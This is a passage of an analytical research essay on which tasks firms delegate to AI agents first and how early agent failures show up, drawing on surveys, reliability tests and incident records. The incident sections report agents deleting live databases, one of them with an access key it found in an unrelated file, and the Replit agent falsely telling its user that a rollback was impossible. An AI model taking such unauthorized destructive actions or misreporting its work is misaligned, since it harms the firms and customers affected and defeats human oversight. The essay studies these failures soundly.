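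Software's large share of the usage records is also due to who the customers are. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise conversations, but 3.4% of US jobs. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of conversations. The consumer and enterprise figures come from the same company's models, so the gap between them probably reflects differences between the customers.

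Comparing tasks among developers alone would remove most of this head start. If familiarity explains the pattern, developers should let agents release changes to live systems about as early as they let them draft tests. If how much harm an error does also matters, they should let agents draft tests well before they let them release changes. A lead based on familiarity should also fade as other workers learn to use agents, as it did at OpenAI, where legal and recruiting staff nearly caught up with engineers within months.

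### Automatic tests

Automatic tests make an agent's work easier to check, which is part of the error-tolerance explanation. But they also help developers train better agents, which is part of the capability explanation. In reinforcement learning, for example, a test can score millions of attempts with little effort.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had a language model rate how feasible this kind of training is for 17,951 O*NET tasks. Tasks that need a body, about 44%, scored zero. The model rated the others on eight properties, including how objectively someone can verify the result and how easily software can access the necessary tools. Data entry keyers scored highest of all occupations, at 76 out of 100, with proofreaders and payroll clerks close behind. Office and administrative occupations averaged 53, nearly as high as computer and mathematical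 occupations at 56.

If these properties decided adoption, clerks should use AI about as much as programmers do. But in the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 27% of data entry keyers used generative AI, compared with 81% of programmers. This counts against the idea that easy verification is enough, but not decisively. The ratings describe what developers could train a model to do, whether or not they have done it. The survey would also miss any agents that took over data entry without the keyers' knowledge.

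The most useful comparisons are between tasks that have either good tests or errors that do little harm, but not both. Engineers can test aircraft control software thoroughly in simulation, but a fault that gets through could kill people. Nobody has an automatic test for a good party invitation, but a bad invitation does little harm. If good tests explain the pattern, agents should be used for the control software first, provided that they are equally good at both tasks.

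### Access to the systems

An agent cannot reconcile accounts that it cannot open. Even when work is done on a computer, as in management and law, passwords and company rules may block an agent's access to the files.

Use of OpenAI's Codex varies greatly between groups with the same models. In the four weeks before June 11, 2026, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts used Codex, while the rest used only ChatGPT. The share using Codex was 17.3% at outside organizations and included almost all OpenAI staff. Johnston and colleagues argue that use would look similar everywhere if it depended only on what the model can do. They suggest that it also depends on access to files and systems, skills, management expectations and how the work is reviewed. Their comparison cannot separate these causes, because the three groups also do different work.

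A cleaner comparison would be a hospital that connects an agent to its appointment and prescribing systems on the same day. The agent should soon be working in both if access was the only obstacle, but should start with appointments if error tolerance matters. However, the hospital may have put off connecting the prescribing system because mistakes there are dangerous, in which case low error tolerance caused the lack of access.

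### Licensing

A law that requires a human signature can keep agents out of a task even when mistakes are harmless. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's accountability ratings identify tasks with such requirements, but many of these tasks are also dangerous.

Comparing states with different licensing rules could separate the effect of licensing from that of error tolerance. Oregon requires a license to prepare tax returns for pay, while most US states do not. A faulty return does about the same damage in Oregon as in other states, so a lower rate of delegation to AI agents in Oregon would suggest that licensing reduces delegation.

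Controlling for licensing can also hide a real effect of error severity. Governments license doctors largely because medical mistakes are serious, so a comparison among licensed tasks leaves out one way that the risk of serious errors keeps agents from being deployed. Researchers should report the effect of error severity both with and without this control.

### Work that people want to keep

Workers welcomed automation for 46.1% of the 844 tasks covered by *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Those who resisted it worried about losing the human touch, creative control or their say in decisions. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) found that workers were more willing to hand over a task the less meaningful they considered it. But a task that workers find meaningless can still have little tolerance for error. Checking the labels on drug packages, for example, is dull,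 but a missed mistake could be fatal.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults, all of whom had used AI, about 45 tasks an agent might do at home and at work. Each person rated nine of them. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than tasks involving their health or profession. They were also more willing if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less willing if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference after adjusting for the other factors.

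Health tasks are both personal and risky, so respondents' lower willingness to delegate them fits either explanation. Many wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept the final decision. They may value control for its own sake, or want to catch mistakes before the step that is hardest to undo.

Workers' wishes may have little influence on where agents are deployed. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation in *Future of Work with AI Agents* accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use. That share may be low because those occupations employ few people, but employers also make many of the deployment decisions.

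Professionals may also hold back to protect their position, which could be one reason highly paid graduate occupations score low in the skill-file index. Lee and colleagues suggest watching the gap as agents improve. A narrowing gap would suggest that the work is hard to specify, and a persistent one that professionals are choosing to hold back. But fear of errors could also make the gap persist. A lawyer protecting her expertise might refuse to give an agent legal reasoning even for a training exercise, where mistakes do no harm, while one who fears mistakes would hand over the exercise but keep the court filing.

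### Who does the task

AI use may depend more on who does a task than on which task it is. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, differences between tasks explained 11% of the variation in AI use, and adding the individual worker raised this to 44%. The increase includes the effect of anything that stays the same across a person's tasks, such as skill, enthusiasm, occupation and the employer's rules.

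Experience with one task seems to carry over to others. Current users who had already used AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more tasks than newer users did. Bick and colleagues also estimate that raising AI use by 10 percentage points across a worker's other tasks makes the worker 5.4 to 7.0 points more likely to use it for a given task. To reduce the influence of personal enthusiasm, they predicted a worker's AI use on the other tasks from how often other people use AI for those tasks. The estimate still assumes that enthusiasts do not end up in jobs with more AI-friendly tasks.

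If delegation spreads in the same way, programmers could adopt agents early for documentation and planning because they already use them for code, even if those tasks tolerate errors poorly.

Differences between tasks can still be large despite the 11% figure. Suppose 20% of workers use AI for one task and 40% for another, and equal numbers of people do each. The second rate is twice as high, yet task explains less than 5% of the variation in individual yes-or-no answers. A forecast of which tasks agents enter first needs to predict the rates, so it could be accurate even though individuals differ a lot.

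### How error ratings could mislead

A simple correlation between O*NET's error ratings and AI use could come entirely from other features of jobs. The November 2026 study *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* shows how large this problem can be for 21 other working conditions.

Within broad occupational groups, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on the Eloundou exposure measure scored, on average, 0.34 standard deviations lower for bad working conditions. This difference shrank to 0.09 after controlling for climbing, kneeling, bending and standing, and was about 0.10 after also controlling for wages and required preparation (95% confidence interval from 0.21 lower to 0.02 higher). With the Felten, Raj and Seamans exposure scores, the difference was 0.53 before these controls and 0.19 after them (95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.05 lower).

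The seriousness of errors could appear to predict AI use only because jobs with dangerous errors are more often physical. Suppose AI use is 10% in physical jobs and 50% in desk jobs, regardless of how serious errors are. If 80% of the occupations with dangerous errors are physical, but only 40% of the others are, average use will be 18% in the first group and 34% in the second. A researcher who ignored physical work might attribute the 16-point gap to fear of mistakes.

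Capability can look too important for the same reason. Across 101 countries, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of work that agents could take over and the use of Claude per working-age adult. But richer countries have more office work, and their people can more easily afford AI and computers.

### A fair test

A fair test would follow concrete, individual tasks, such as refunding a customer for a damaged item, instead of occupations. The sample should include tasks that nobody has yet given to an agent. The outcome for each task would be the share of real cases that an agent handles without a person approving each step, even if someone reviews the finished result. Employers' records would be a better source than workers' answers.

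Researchers could then fit this equation:

log odds of delegation = b₀ + b₁ × capability + b₂ × ln(C) + b₃ × ln(t) + b₄ × ln(C) × ln(t) + controls

Here C is error cost and t is task length. If researchers measure both logarithms from their averages, b₂ gives the effect of error cost for a task of average length, and b₃ gives the effect of length when error cost is average. A negative b₄ would mean that delegation falls more steeply with length when error cost is higher. The controls would cover whether the agent can reach the systems, whether the law requires a human, and whether the task needs physical presence.

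Researchers should measure capability as a current agent's success rate on several examples of the task, using the tools it would have at work. They could measure task length by timing people, and error cost from repair bills, insurance claims and incident reports. Ratings exist for all three controls, but no public dataset appears to record where agents are deployed first across the economy.

Checking cost is harder to classify. Catalini and colleagues treat it as a separate hurdle from the cost of producing the work. A fair test should run both with and without it, to show how much of the effect of error cost depends on what people can check.

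Researchers should judge each forecast by its accuracy on later data. For example, they could fit the equation to delegation up to mid-2027 and predict which of the remaining tasks agents take over in the next year. They would compare forecasts based on capability alone, on error tolerance and task length alone, and on all three, with the same controls in each. If agents took over 30% of the tasks with high error tolerance and 20% of otherwise similar tasks with low error tolerance, about 290 tasks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

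| Result | Weak form | Strong form | Capability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of higher error cost at equal success rates | Less delegation | Less delegation | None |
| Effect of greater length at equal success rates | Less delegation | Less delegation | None |
| Adding error cost and length to a capability forecast | Improves it | Improves it | Does not improve it |
| Error cost and length alone against capability alone | Either may win | Error cost and length win | Capability wins |

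Researchers should commit to these directions in advance, especially for length, because the delegation rule alone favors longer tasks even when success rates are the same at every length. Suppose an agent fails 5% of the time and a person 2%, an error costs $10,000, and delegation saves $95 for each hour of human work. The agent's extra errors cost an average of $300 per task, so only tasks longer than about 3.2 hours are worth delegating.

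Short tasks could still go first because employers can test agents on them sooner. In the earlier example, an employer needed 101 successes in a row to be confident that an agent was reliable enough for work where an error costs $10,000. That many successes would represent about 34 hours of human work for 20-minute tasks, but two working years for 40-hour tasks. If this is the reason, the advantage of short tasks should shrink as employers gain experience.

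### Natural experiments

Events that change only one of the causes would give stronger evidence than a comparison of different tasks. For example, a new model with a longer time horizon raises success rates without changing the cost of an error. Suppose a task costs $100 with a person, who fails 2% of the time, and $5 with an agent, whose success rate rises from 90% to 96% with the new model. Under the delegation rule, the task becomes worth delegating if an error costs between about $1,200 and $4,750. Delegation should therefore rise only in that range, because the task was already worth delegating when errors cost less and still isn't when they cost more. If capability alone mattered, delegation would rise equally at every error cost.

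Other changes often coincide with the release of a new model. Johnston and colleagues' growth chart shows that Codex gained desktop apps and became available to free users while its use by non-developers was growing. A company could better separate a new model's effect from that of other changes by giving the model to randomly chosen teams a few months before the rest.

An undo feature does the reverse by making errors cheaper without improving the model. For example, a payment service could hold every transfer for a day so that customers can cancel it. If they catch 90% of the mistakes in time and lose nothing on those, the average cost of a $2,000 error falls to $200, and the success rate the agent needs falls from about 93% to 50.5%. Delegation should rise for payments but not for other tasks in the same software. If the service first gives the feature to a random half of its customers,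 advertising and general enthusiasm for agents cannot explain any difference in delegation between the two halves.

A change in liability law would show whether firms respond to harm that they previously left to others. If one state makes firms pay for all the damage their agents do, researchers can compare delegation there and in neighboring states before and after the change. Delegation should fall, or grow more slowly, mainly for tasks whose errors hurt outsiders, and should hardly change for tasks where the firm already paid for its own mistakes. If the law affects both kinds of task equally, it may simply have made firms more nervous about AI in general.

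## Which failures reach the real world first?

If agents go first to work where mistakes are cheap, most early failures should be small, frequent and unreported. The expected number of failures is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate. Multiplying that by the error cost gives the expected loss. Here is an invented comparison of two kinds of work that agents might do in a year:

| | Work where errors are cheap | Work where errors are expensive |
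|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Cost of a failure | $20 | $1 million |
| Expected failures | 500,000 | 10 |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |

Both kinds of failure have an expected loss of $10 million a year, but a $20 failure would happen about once a minute and a $1 million failure about once every five weeks. In the first month, agents would have about 42,000 cheap failures and a 43% chance of no expensive ones. The yearly loss from expensive failures would also be much harder to predict, typically differing from the expected loss by about $3 million, compared with about $14,000 for cheap failures.

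The delegation rule helps explain why failures become rarer as they become more expensive. If an agent saves $95 per task and each failure costs $10,000, an employer who bears the whole loss will accept up to 95 more failures per 10,000 tasks than a person would make. If each failure costs $1 million, the employer will accept only about one more. The extra loss can reach $95 per task in both cases, so agents in high-stakes work could fail very rarely and still do as much damage per task as agents in low-stakes work.

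### Where early failures should appear

Employers have little reason to check for the cheapest errors. If an agent fails on 5% of tasks and each failure costs $20, mistakes cost an average of $1 per task, so even a perfect check is worth at most $1. That buys two minutes of work from an employee who costs $30 an hour. An employer who sensibly skips the check won't learn how often the agent fails.

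Other early failures will be expensive mainly for people outside the firm, since a firm may use agents wherever its own share of the loss is small. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. An agent that handles refunds could make the same mistake, and many customers would not go to a tribunal over such a sum.

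Lawyers who cite cases that AI invented also waste the time of judges and opposing lawyers. These failures fit the delegation rule less well, because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and risks a fine for not checking.

Employers may also underestimate the cost of failures when the expensive ones are rare. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 failures cost $20 each and the other costs $1 million. The average failure then costs about $1,020. At a 5% failure rate, the expected loss is $51 per task, compared with $1 if every failure cost $20. An employer who has seen 300 failures has a 74% chance of having seen only $20 failures.

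A coding agent usually fails by writing bad code, but one with access to live data could also delete the company's records. The harm an error can do therefore depends on what the agent can access as well as on its task. Ratings of occupations or task descriptions don't account for this access.

### Agent accidents in 2025 and 2026

Several of the best-documented agent accidents began with routine jobs. Nobody appears to have recorded beforehand how much harm an error could do, so the table lists what people apparently relied on to limit the damage.

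| Case | Task | What people relied on | Loss | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application | A declared freeze on changes | The live database | Yes, with the platform's rollback |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), December 2025 | Changing a live system | Access controls, which turned out to be misconfigured | One service in one region, reportedly for 13 hours | The service came back, but users lost the time |
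| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Moving a website to new hosting | The belief that the agent was deleting only duplicates | 2.5 years of course records, for about 24 hours | Yes, from a copy that only AWS could see |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in a test environment | The belief that an access key could only manage domain names | The live database and its backups, with an outage of over 30 hours | The data came back, but customers lost time |

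*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) summarizes the three database deletions. In each one, the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data survived only because of a system the agent could not reach.

The DataTalks.Club accident resulted from several small decisions, which Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site, describes in his newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he put a second website in the same cloud setup as the course platform, although the agent, Claude Code, advised against it. He managed both with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing what exists. That file was on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again.

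Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. He then copied the old file across, and the agent loaded it without his noticing. The agent used Terraform to destroy everything on Terraform's list, which included the live database, and the automatic backups disappeared too. Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and AWS eventually restored a copy that he had not been able to see.

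At PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, an AI agent ran into a login problem while working on a test system. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The founder, who posts on X as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The Daily WTF quotes his explanation that the company had created the key only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

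Railway, the hosting company, explains in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the programming interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. By then, according to Particle News, rental businesses that used PocketOS had been reconstructing reservations from payments, calendars and emails, so they bore part of the loss.

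Amazon disputes how much AI contributed to its outages. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to delete and re-create a system in December. The outage reportedly lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed user error, specifically the access controls, and said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Both explanations can be true, because an agent can do this kind of damage only if someone has given it enough access.

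In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage (Fortune, 2026). Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, the company said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki (Wharton, *Developments in Accountable AI*). The engineer took the harmful step, so this was a failure of AI advice rather than of delegating a task to an agent.

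Data deleted by an agent can't always be recovered. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In another case, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased the finished season of a television show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

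These accidents support the prediction that people will underestimate how much harm mistakes can do in some tasks. They don't show how often this happens, because harmless mistakes, such as an agent deleting a worthless test file, don't make the news.

### What decides the damage

Kaya and colleagues also ran experiments to find out why some mistakes do more damage than others. They gave six small open-weight models database jobs, such as clearing old test data or freeing disk space, that had hidden dangers, and ran 9,468 trials on nine database engines. They counted a loss as permanent only if the engine's own recovery features could not reverse it.

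With default settings, agents caused no permanent losses in the 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or removes a table. They caused such losses in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The rate varied about as much between models, from 3.0% to 16.8%. In more than half of the trials with losses, however, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of one table.

Agents also confused test data with live data. In Valkey, a database engine, every connection starts in the database where the researchers had put the live data. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with losses, the agent meant to empty the test database but emptied the live one.

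In a separate experiment without any AI, Kaya and colleagues used scripts to make 22 typical mistakes on four database engines. The minimum backup setup recommended by the vendors reversed every loss of protected records, so the same mistake can be minor or disastrous depending on how the operator sets up the database. The AI models they tested were much weaker than the best agents of 2026, so their failure rates are probably higher than those of current products, but better models do not make a deletion easier to reverse.

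### What incident counts leave out

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events made public between 2022 and September 2026. It merges reports of the same event and separates real harm from demonstrations of what could go wrong.

| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
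| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A vulnerability that someone found and disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Real harm occurred in 95% of the recorded failures that involved no attacker, but this figure can't be applied to all such failures because people seldom publicize harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident. They also count a campaign with many victims as one record, so the number of records doesn't show how many people were affected.

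The number of known cases varies by source. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, about twice as many as the registry. The gap could reflect Cyera's commercial interest as a seller of AI security products, or differences in how the two sources define and search for cases.

Comparisons within a catalog can also mislead. Among registry records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 8% of cases with assistants and 54% of cases with fully autonomous systems. But the records on fully autonomous systems include many more real accidents and attacks, while those on less autonomous systems are mostly disclosed vulnerabilities and demonstrations, so the gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous.

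Reports from programmers seem to contradict the prediction that most early failures are small. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures, nearly 60% of them of high or critical severity. Of these failures, 170 led to data loss and 101 to security breaches.

A reporting bias could produce this figure even if serious failures were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 failures are serious, and users report half of those but only one in 300 of the rest. They would file 50 reports of serious failures and 33 of minor ones, so about 60% of the reports would be about serious failures. The study also looked specifically for safety failures, which leaves out ordinary bugs.

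### Reliability tests

Researchers who run their own tests see every failure, so reporting bias is not a problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, which involved web browsing and files, and 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

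Their 12 measures cover consistency, robustness to such changes, whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its violations of the rules would do. For example, they measure the consistency of outcomes by averaging this score over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at every task scores 0.36. An employer can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second may fail on any task.

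Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, even though success rates rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. In customer service, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, while severe violations were rare. This fits the prediction that small errors would be frequent and that customers would bear part of the harm. Newer models did break fewer rules.

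### What users notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what the user expected. They sorted the failures into 23 types. The most common was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%). Exposing private information accounted for 2.5%. These are percentages of reported failures, which are a poor guide to the failures users experience.

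They then surveyed 73 people who often delegate to agents. When asked to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 described a specific one. Each participant then read descriptions of five types of failure and said which they had experienced. How often people had experienced a type of failure had almost no correlation with how often it appeared on Reddit. Of those asked about excessive flattery or apology, 81% had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

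The types of failure that participants considered most serious, such as bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking, also tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61). If this is right, the record is missing some serious failures as well as minor ones. However, participants were judging short scenarios, and the study did not measure how quickly people notice such failures in practice.

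Agents do not always report the damage they cause. In the database experiments, at least 20% of the trials with damage ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns first. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user later said he should have challenged what it told him (Fortune, 2025).

### Risks that have not happened yet

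La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to identify workplace risks before they appear in incident databases. They had GPT-4o-mini write 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 computer-based tasks from O*NET. Forty-five workers each rated the plausibility of ten scenarios from their own occupation, and the average rating was 4.03 out of 5.

Wrong actions and advice by agents made up 30.6% of the scenarios, and the model rated 88% of these as high or critical severity. The loss of workers' skills and oversight made up 21.3%, and 79% of these had limited severity. Nearly all the scenarios about lost skills involved an AI that assists a worker, while 91% of those about financial losses involved full automation.

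The percentages measure each kind of failure's share of the scenarios, not how often it will occur. A wrong diagnosis that happens once in a million cases and a filing error that happens every day each count as one scenario. Early failures could therefore still be mostly small, even though many of the scenarios are severe.

The model's scenarios also included no geopolitical or security risks. La Malfa and colleagues had to create a category for these when they added 222 real incidents from public databases.

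### What a clean record cannot rule out

A long period without a disaster gives limited assurance that disasters are rare. Suppose that each run has the same independent chance r of a severe failure. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

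After 10,000 runs without a severe failure, the true rate of severe failures could still be as high as one in 3,333. If a severe failure costs $1 million, the expected loss could be as high as $300 per task, about three times the $95 labor saving in the earlier examples. The employer would need about 31,500 runs without a severe failure to bring that upper bound down to $95. A single severe failure in 10,000 runs would raise the upper bound on the rate to about one in 2,100.

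Most tests of agents are far smaller. In the airline test by Rabanser and colleagues, each model attempted 26 tasks five times, for 130 runs in total. A model that committed no severe violations in those runs could still have a true violation rate as high as one in 43 runs.

The real uncertainty is usually larger than the formula implies. An agent tends to succeed or fail repeatedly at the same task, so 10,000 runs of the same 50 tasks provide less evidence than 10,000 independent observations. If people notice only half of the severe failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. The count should also restart, at least in part, when the developer replaces the model or the employer gives the agent new tools.

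Clean runs are evidence about a failure only if that failure could have happened in them. An agent without access to a live database cannot delete it, so even a million clean runs in a test environment can't show how often the agent would delete the database if it had access. Studies of past failures can have the same gap. None of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined changed a shared or outside system, so those runs can't be used to study how to recover from damage to such a system.

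### Are cheap failures a good way to learn?

The best argument for starting with error-tolerant work is that employers can observe many failures at little cost. If 5% of tasks fail and each failure costs $20, an employer who reviews 2,000 tasks will see about 100 failures, which cost about $2,000 in total, plus the cost of the review. In work where 0.1% of tasks fail and each failure costs $1 million, seeing 100 failures would take about 100,000 tasks and cost about $100 million.

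Lessons from minor failures can also protect more important work. An agent that confuses two test databases reveals a weakness that could later destroy live data. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies investigate incidents and require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to regular use, as aviation does. Serious accidents can lead to improvements too. Railway's new delay protects all its customers, and Grigorev now runs every destructive command himself.

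The opposing argument is that when agents succeed at work where failures cost little, people come to trust them with work where failures cost a lot. After 59 successes in a row, an employer can be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 5% of the time. If each failure costs $20, this limits the expected loss to about $1 per task. If the employer then gives the agent work where a failure costs $1 million, the same record is compatible with an expected loss of $50,000 per task.

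The survey by Mittal and colleagues fits this concern. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. They may have learned correctly that most failures are manageable. But the survey sampled frequent users, so people who had given up on agents after a serious loss were unlikely to take part. Similar doubts apply to the finding that experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more often.

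People may also learn the wrong remedy. The survey's participants most often proposed better instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term measures. Those who had experienced a failure tended to suggest new instructions or more checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest limiting what the agent can do. Better instructions may be enough when the agent rewrites too much of a document, but instructions did not prevent any of the three database deletions.

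Other industries have mistaken a good record on small accidents for evidence of safety. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Preventing slips and falls does little to prevent explosions, because they have different causes.

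An employer could test how much trust carries over from low-risk to high-risk work. It could have a random half of its staff use an agent on low-risk tasks for three months, then ask all staff to use the agent on a copy of a customer database that they believe is live. If the experienced half gave the agent more access or checked its work less, but were no better at catching its mistakes, that would support the concern about misplaced trust.

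Employers can separate the two effects without waiting for that result. They can learn from low-stakes failures how an agent goes wrong, and still require new evidence before giving it access to anything they could not restore.
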